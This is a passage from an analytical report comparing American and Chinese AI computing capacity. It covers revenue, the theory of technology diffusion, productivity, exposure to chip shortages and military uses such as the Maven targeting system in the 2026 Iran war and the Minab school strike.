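| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, which can mislead when sales are changing quickly. Rhodium's estimates are similar, although it puts DeepSeek at only $500 million, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models and leave out much of what AI adds to their advertising and shopping businesses. The comparison also excludes Google and Microsoft.

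The revenue gap of about 10 to 1 is close to the 7 to 1 gap in computing capacity, but price differences could explain most of the revenue gap. Chinese models cost $0.04 to $0.50 per task, top GPT models $1 to $2, and Claude models $2 to $4, according to test data in Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). The calculation below divides each developer's revenue by the middle of its price range.

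| | Revenue | Price per task | Tasks that would earn this revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $3.00 | 22 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $1.50 | 27 billion |
| Six Chinese companies | $11 billion | $0.27 | 41 billion |

On these assumptions, the Chinese companies would do almost as many tasks as the two American ones. If they charged prices at the top of the Chinese range, they would do about half as many. The calculation is only illustrative, because many customers pay for subscriptions rather than tasks. Customers who pay ten times as much for an American model presumably also expect better work from it.

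Open-weight models make a developer's revenue an even poorer measure of use, because other companies can sell access to them too. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash and began selling access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Twelve other companies were offering the model a day later, and 26 by mid-September, eight of them at lower prices. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, while total use grew by 17%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

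Companies anywhere can host these models. When an American cloud company runs a Chinese model for an American customer, the computing capacity, most of the revenue and any gain in productivity are American. Moonshot is trying to collect some of this revenue. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to sign a commercial agreement, and it has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from the model. Moonshot may not be able to enforce the licence, because courts have not settled whether copyright covers a model's weights.

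OpenRouter's data show that a company's share of use can differ widely from its share of revenue. Chinese models process 46.4% of the platform's tokens and American ones 35.7%, Exame reports. Anthropic processes only 14.8% but receives more than half of customer spending there. OpenRouter mostly attracts developers who compare prices, so its data probably overstate the Chinese share of the wider market.

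Chinese companies also find it hard to charge customers at home. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that text-based AI earns little inside China and that foreign demand now drives Chinese labs' revenue growth. Only about 6% of MiniMax's app users in the first nine months of 2025 paid, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%. ChatGPT's share of paying users was similar, at 5%, but its Plus subscription costs $20 a month, while Z.ai charges about 79 yuan ($12) for its chatbot.

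Neither country's AI revenue comes close to covering its investment. OpenAI and Anthropic earn about 13 cents for every dollar of this year's American data center investment, and the six Chinese companies earn about 8 cents for every dollar of China's. Data centers also earn income from other sources, such as cloud customers and advertising, but those are under pressure too. Rhodium Group reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had free cash flow of minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with 170 billion yuan in 2025.

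### Ding's theory of diffusion

The largest economic gains from AI may go to the companies that use it rather than those that sell it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding supports this with a historical argument that countries became economic leaders mainly through diffusion, the spread of a technology through the firms and organisations that could use it. He argues that inventing the technology first, or dominating the industry that sold it, mattered less. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful in many industries and take decades to spread.

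One of his cases compares Germany and the United States in the late 19th century. German companies dominated synthetic dyes, and German universities led in chemistry. The United States was behind in much of this science, but its manufacturers used machine tools to make interchangeable parts for sewing machines, bicycles and farm equipment. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could bring these methods to one industry after another. The United States became the leading economy, even though Germany was ahead in some of the most advanced industries.

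If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of six to eight months in the best models matters less than having enough people who can put AI to work in hospitals, banks and factories. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly describes China's strategy as an attempt to industrialise the use of AI rather than win the race for the best model.

The main objection is that AI may not spread like earlier technologies. Unlike a machine tool, AI can help train its users, write the software that connects it to a company's systems, and help develop better AI. If that process becomes fast enough, the country with the best models could pull far ahead while others are still learning to use older ones. Ding's evidence also comes from only a few industrial revolutions, and the countries involved differed in other ways. The United States, for example, had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials.

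Ding's theory isn't necessarily an argument against building data centers. A factory that bought a machine tool could use it for years, but a company that uses AI needs computing power for every request. Widespread use therefore takes a lot of capacity, although that capacity can be in another country.

### China's AI Plus targets

China's government has made the spread of AI an official goal. The State Council's AI Plus guidelines of August 2025 call for "new-generation" smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The guidelines cover six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

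The guidelines don't specify whether the 90% target refers to people, companies or devices. People often shorten it to "90% AI adoption", which sounds as though 90% of companies will use AI in their work. If phones with built-in AI assistants count, manufacturers could meet much of the target by changing what they sell, whether or not anyone works differently.

Even a clear count of the companies using AI would be a poor measure of how much they use it. If all companies were the same size and 90% of them used AI for 1% of their work, it would help with 0.9% of all work. If only 30% used it, but for 10% of their work, it would help with 3%.

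The US Census Bureau defines AI use more narrowly than AI Plus does. Every two weeks, it asks companies whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Soto and colleagues report that the share answering yes is rising and generally higher among large companies. Other surveys suggest that many companies that use AI still use it only lightly.

### Adoption in the two countries

In an Edelman survey, 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans (Fortune, 2026). Trust makes adoption easier, but it may not reflect how much people use AI, since even those who distrust it may use it at work.

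Among Chinese AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen about 170 million and DeepSeek about 130 million, though many people use more than one. ChatGPT's users are spread across many countries, so its total can't be used to compare the United States with China.

China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to a National Data Administration figure that Gordon (2026) reports. That is about 100,000 tokens per person, far more than most people read or write with a chatbot, so much of the total probably comes from software that calls AI models automatically, including agents. The count doesn't distinguish a factory's quality checks from a video app's recommendations or an agent that keeps repeating a failed task.

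A rough calculation suggests how much computing power these tokens take. A model that uses 30 billion of its parameters for each token needs about 60 billion operations per token. If chips reach 20% of their rated speed, then:

140 trillion × 60 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 0.2 ≈ 490 EFLOPS

China's official total computing capacity in March 2026 was 1,882 EFLOPS, so the country's daily use would have taken about a quarter of it. Larger models or less efficient chips would raise that share. On these assumptions, China has enough capacity for most people to use AI in simple ways, and the shortage has more effect on heavier uses, such as agents and training.

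Direct comparisons of companies are rare. A US think tank surveyed 1,181 Chinese and American firms in 2026 and found that China was strong in AI for the physical world (Zhou, 2026), which would fit Beijing's emphasis on factories and robots. American companies probably lead in paid use of AI for office work and programming, because these are big markets for Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that some American startups and Fortune 500 companies are quietly adding Chinese models to their operations because the models are cheap and good enough.

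### Productivity

Experiments consistently find that AI makes people faster at particular tasks. In one of the best known, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best ones became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

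Gains like these haven't clearly appeared in national statistics. Soto and colleagues divided American industries into three groups by how much AI could affect them. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so the difference may have little to do with AI.

One explanation is that faster work on one task doesn't always mean more output. A programmer may write code 10% faster and then wait just as long for a colleague to check it. Economists often estimate the national effect with a simple product:

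national productivity gain ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving

If AI makes tasks worth 5% of GDP 15% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.75% in total. Daron Acemoglu used this approach in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* to estimate a gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years. His evidence came from early AI tools, but agents can now complete much longer tasks. If AI cut the cost of tasks worth 30% of GDP by 40%, the gain would be 12%.

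Economic gains from AI may also take time to appear, because companies have to reorganise their work and connect AI to their own systems. With earlier general-purpose technologies, the measured gains came years after the investment. Statistics can miss gains in services, too. If AI lets an accounting firm do the same work for half the price, its revenue falls, and statisticians who infer output from revenue may record a decline.

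The Federal Reserve economists list several signs that would point to a wider effect, such as productivity growing faster in highly exposed industries than in others, or gains beginning to follow investment. Neither sign would prove that national computing capacity was the cause, and their note doesn't estimate how much growth an extra unit of capacity produces. Qian and Liu modeled how AI could raise output in China and the United States, but their simulation depends on assumptions about that link and can't test them.

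### Testing whether capacity is the cause

A simple comparison of countries can't show that capacity causes growth. Rich countries with many software companies build more data centers, so capacity and income could rise together even if data centers didn't raise productivity. A better study would look at companies whose access to computing changed for reasons unrelated to demand.

The new US rule on rented chips may provide such a case. From February 2027, some Chinese companies could lose large clusters abroad, while others rent little there and would be mostly unaffected. If capacity matters, customers of the first group should face higher prices or slower service, so they should use less AI and fall behind similar companies in output per worker. Researchers would also have to rule out worse models or a slump in the customers' own industry as the cause.

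Comparing Chinese provinces would be less useful, because a data center raises Inner Mongolia's GDP during construction, but the company that benefits from its computing power may be in Shenzhen. A real gain in productivity should last after construction ends and appear where the customers are.

It is harder to test whether a country has to own the capacity to benefit economically. Researchers would need to compare companies that use domestic data centers with similar companies that rent the same amount of computing abroad. If both groups gained equally, the benefit would come from access to computing rather than its location, at least while foreign suppliers kept selling.

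### What a chip shortage would do

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Epoch traced chips through input-output tables to model a crisis over Taiwan and a split between the US and Chinese economies.

An input-output table shows how much each industry buys from every other. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, maps countries' dependence on chips with tables that separate them from other electronics. This makes it possible to count the chips inside the parts that a company buys as well as those it buys directly. If $100 worth of cars contains $2 of chips and $20 of other electronics, and chips make up 15% of the value of those electronics, the cars depend on $5 of chips in total. For a whole economy, the calculation is

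total inputs per dollar of final output = I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^−1

where A is the table of direct purchases per dollar of output and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the final product itself. Each further term adds the suppliers one step back. China's score is probably higher because factories that use a lot of chips make up more of its economy.

Such tables can understate the damage from a shortage, because a missing $5 chip can hold up a $30,000 car, or overstate it if companies find substitutes. Bloomberg Economics considered a broader scenario and estimated that a war over Taiwan would cut GDP by 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States in the first year (Insurance Journal, 2026). China's proportional loss would be 1.7 times America's, a smaller ratio than Epoch AI's 2.7, but a war would also harm both countries in ways unrelated to chips.

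American AI data centers are more exposed than Chinese ones to a halt in Taiwan's chip production, because Nvidia's processors come mainly from Taiwan and Huawei's from mainland China. If Taiwan's factories stopped, American companies would lose most of their supply of new AI chips, although TSMC's plants in Arizona could still make some. The companies would keep the chips they already had, and at its 2026 rate of about 1.1 million H100 equivalents a year, China's chip industry would need almost 13 years to make as much computing power as the five largest American hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025.

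## Whether capacity brings military advantage

A country's data centers help it in war only if its armed forces can get access to them, use them to build useful systems, adopt those systems and fight better as a result. Clancy and Naugle (2026) skip these steps in *AI Sovereignty* by assuming that a nation's total computing capacity determines its power in AI. That assumption fits some military uses much better than others.

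Of all the steps, researchers have measured only national capacity reasonably well. The United States has about seven times as much as China.

### Military access to private chips

Private companies own nearly all American AI capacity, so the military mostly gets access through contracts. The military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. For fiscal year 2027, the Defense Department requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* That is about 0.3% of what the four biggest American spenders plan to invest in 2026.

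Besides money, another obstacle is that Maven runs on classified networks, where few AI models are available. Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models there, and its Claude models provided Maven's language features.

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026 because the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires military suppliers to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. A federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one in September. In August a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic has asked the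 full appeals court to rehear its case.

The dispute hasn't cut the Pentagon off from advanced AI, because SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply its classified networks. But replacing a model on those networks takes a lot of work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department would never again depend on a single model.

Both governments can also compel companies to help. The US Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of commercial ones. China's National Defense Mobilization Law allows the state to requisition civilian property in an emergency, and the state already owns the telecom carriers. Beijing can probably take over private computing more easily than Washington, but China has less of it. If the Chinese military used a tenth of the country's 2.6 million H100e, the Pentagon could match that with less than 2% of what the five largest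 American hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025.

### Four uses and the computing they need

The needs in this table are rough, and the first and third rows come from the calculations below.

| Use | Where the computing happens | Rough need |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and targeting | Data centers on classified networks | About 1,000 H100e |
| Autonomous weapons | A small chip in each weapon | Far less than one H100e each |
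| Cyber operations | Data centers | Hundreds of H100e for one large search |
| Research and simulation | Data centers and supercomputers | No clear upper limit |

Finding vehicles or people in video takes surprisingly little computing. In Ukraine, AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front line each month, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Suppose each stream lasts an hour, and the software checks ten frames a second at a trillion operations per frame. A month of video would then take

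50,000 × 3,600 × 10 × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^21 operations

Four H100s running at 20% of their rated speed could keep up with that.

Language models need more computing power. Judging by CSIS's figures, the US military's Maven system now has roughly 80,000 users. If each of them used a million tokens a day, on a model with 100 billion active parameters, the system would need about 900 Nvidia H100 chips. China has far more than that, so the American lead in chips adds little advantage in running a system like Maven.

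Autonomous weapons depend even less on data centers. Jamming can cut a drone's radio link, so the software that guides it over the last stretch has to run on board. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, says in an interview with Schneider in *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that average drone pilots in Ukraine hit their target perhaps 15 to 20% of the time and elite ones up to 75%. With AI guidance, he says, the rate rises above 80% after about 30 minutes of training. At those rates, average pilots use five to seven drones per hit, compared with fewer than 1.3 with AI guidance.

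Russia has much less AI computing capacity than the United States or China, but its forces still have AI-enabled systems. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College publication, describes a Russian reconnaissance drone that detects and tracks targets automatically. For drones like this, the ability to produce them in large numbers probably matters more than data centers.

Computing probably turns into advantage most directly in cyber operations, because many AI agents can search for flaws at once and test automatically whether an attack works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

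1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt to find a flaw has a 1% chance of success, a country that can make 100 attempts has a 63% chance of finding it. A country with seven times the capacity can make 700 attempts and has a 99.9% chance. The extra capacity adds almost nothing if the flaw is easy enough for both countries to find, or if it is beyond the models' ability.

Many cyberattackers can use AI without large data center capacity in their own country. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Their methods were faster and cheaper than before but not new, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

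Code-breaking offers better evidence for the value of advanced models. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. One researcher and a Claude model found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. At an illustrative $4 per chip per hour, that sum would rent about 400 H100s for 60 hours, which many governments could afford.

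On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and are withholding their methods. Washington therefore has a head start in protecting its networks, and could in principle use the knowledge against others. It has that head start because the leading developers are on US territory. Their large stocks of chips helped them build the models, but the final search for weaknesses may not have needed many.

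Military research could use almost any amount of computing. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, tells Schneider that AI might help scientists find materials that make aircraft harder to detect, better batteries for energy weapons or new ways to track submarines. Nobody can predict which will come first, and engineers would still have to turn a discovery into equipment. Counting AI chips by their 8-bit speed is a poor guide to capacity for simulating physical systems such as nuclear weapons, because these simulations often need 64-bit numbers.

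### What the Chinese military buys

Public purchase records give a partial view of the Chinese military's chips and models. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 97 AI chips in records from 2020. American companies such as Nvidia, Xilinx and Intel had designed nearly all of them. The researchers found no public orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

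Those purchases predate the US export controls. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also found patent applications from military-linked universities that cited Nvidia's A100, and fewer that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. In November 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission still described China as seeking Nvidia chips for military AI.

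Tenders leave out secret purchases and any computing the military borrows from state laboratories. They also show what a unit wanted, not necessarily what it received or was able to use. Still, the small quantities suggest that export controls can slow China's AI industry as a whole much more easily than they can keep a few thousand chips from its military. The roughly 900 H100s in the Maven example equal about 0.14% of the median estimate for chips smuggled into China through 2025.

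### What speed did in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a hard test of whether AI brings military advantage. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and marks possible targets. An operator can select a target, compare available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

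American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. CSIS also cites exercises from 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. AI also cut the time for sending threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

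Maven alone can't explain how 1,000 targets were hit in a day, because that also takes a great many aircraft and missiles. Chatham House noted in March that it was unclear how, and how much, American forces were using AI in Iran. Faster targeting can also be less accurate. Air Force Times cites 2024 data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. The software may have improved since.

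By the 38th day of the Iran war, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said they had achieved their military objectives by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, argued in June that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets.

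O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) sees the war as another failure of strategic air power, even with AI's help. Maven helped find and hit targets faster, but destroying them didn't make Iran give in.

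### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By most accounts, they killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so the fullest account comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials.

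The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports Bloomberg's findings. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. An analyst had noted changes there in 2019, but in a system not linked to that database. Before the war, planners had only days to check more than 1,000 targets. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

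The role of AI is in dispute. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* observes that people blame AI for such mistakes even without evidence that anyone used it. In June Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

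Human reviewers also missed the error. Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders all worked from the same wrong classification and were highly confident in it. The order for a huge opening attack left them little time, but without AI, planners might not have been able to prepare so many targets so quickly.

Striking faster leads to more mistakes unless checking improves too. If 0.5% of target records are wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will make one mistake every two days on average, and one that strikes 1,000 will make five a day. AI can help with checking. Since the strike, Palantir has built tools to find inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

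A mistake of this kind could also start a war between the United States and China. CNN reported in September that AI-generated intelligence had led American officials to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They discovered the error only after sending forces to compel an inspection, according to the Wattan news agency.

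### Why some militaries adopt faster

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that adopting a military innovation takes both money and organisational change. Aircraft carriers demand a lot of both, so most navies turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter them. A review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* explains that nuclear weapons widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else because they are expensive but require less reorganisation.

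On this theory, US spending on data centers meets only one of the two conditions. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon must adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, but an article in War on the Rocks argues that using a capability widely matters more than fielding it first. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks to diffusion, using autonomous drones as its example. Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while China's military adopts them faster.

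*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity, which changed warfare through many separate uses, including radio, searchlights and the control of naval guns. Most of these took decades to spread. The US Navy needed about 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Electricity also made factories more productive, which helped countries produce more for war.

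Ding and Dafoe argue that militaries with a strong civilian industry behind them gained the most from electricity. Russia's army promoted electrification before the First World War, but the country had no leading electrical companies and few trained engineers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could follow Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, so general backwardness can't fully explain its failure with electricity.

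This theory supports the idea that national AI capacity matters in war, but mostly as part of a broad industry with many trained engineers. It also implies that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s. Electricity is only one case, though, and Maven's rapid growth since 2024 suggests a faster pace, although a large number of users doesn't prove that an army fights differently.

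In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) thought that commercial AI might spread quickly and help weaker countries catch up militarily, but that high computing costs could prevent this. Ding and Dafoe instead expect countries with a strong AI industry to stay ahead. The United States and China both have one, so their theory doesn't clearly favour either country.

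### The case for a decisive advantage

Some people expect the first very advanced AI systems to give their owner a decisive military advantage. In its 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The argument that such systems would bring a decisive advantage depends on four premises.

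| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| AGI will bring a sudden jump in military power | AI may improve gradually, with no clear moment when AGI arrives |
| The leader will keep its advantage long enough to use it | The best Chinese models have been only six to eight months behind |
| The leader's armed forces will adopt AGI in that time | Budgets, testing and bureaucracy often delay new technology |
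| AGI will overcome everything the rival has, including nuclear weapons | The rival needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate |

The strongest reply to the first two objections is that if AI speeds up its own development, a six-month lead could equal several years of progress at the earlier pace. AI could also speed up adoption, particularly in cyber operations, where new capabilities can be used without manufacturing new equipment.

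The hardest premise to defend is that AI would let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces. If the rival has ten nuclear-armed submarines at sea, and AI gives the attacker an independent 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60% (0.95^10). Even at 99% per submarine, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives. AI might also help the defender hide its submarines. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands.

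A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, even if that expectation was mistaken. Horowitz thinks this is very unlikely, because the attacker would have to be almost certain that coming second would be worthless, and would need to know exactly what to hit and when. Governments have very rarely started a war this way without an existing crisis. Theft, sabotage and cyberattacks are less risky, and Horowitz expects AI companies already face cyberattacks every day.

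### Data centers as targets

Data centers have become military targets. On 1 March 2026, Iran attacked two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain. Clancy and Naugle report that the attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened the $30 billion Stargate site in the Emirates but didn't carry out the threat. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the worldwide build-out.

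Large data centers are hard to hide because their cooling equipment is visible from space. An attacker may be able to disable a site without hitting the computers, because it also depends on substations, a gas supply and cooling water. Colossus 2 has computing power equal to about 8% of what the five largest American hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 3% of China's official total. The United States would therefore lose more computing power in a strike on its largest site than China would in a strike on Horinger, but it would also have far more left.

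Military systems such as Maven would be easier to protect than the companies' training clusters. At OpenAI's ratio of 920 H100e per megawatt, the 900 H100s in the earlier example would need about one megawatt, so the Pentagon could keep copies of such a system at several bases. Losing a giant campus would harm AI research and commercial customers more than it would harm these military systems.

The risk of attack also depends on location. The Gulf sites are within range of Iran's drones, while an open attack on a site in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. Sabotage or a cyberattack on the power supply is a more likely threat there, because the attacker could hope to avoid blame.
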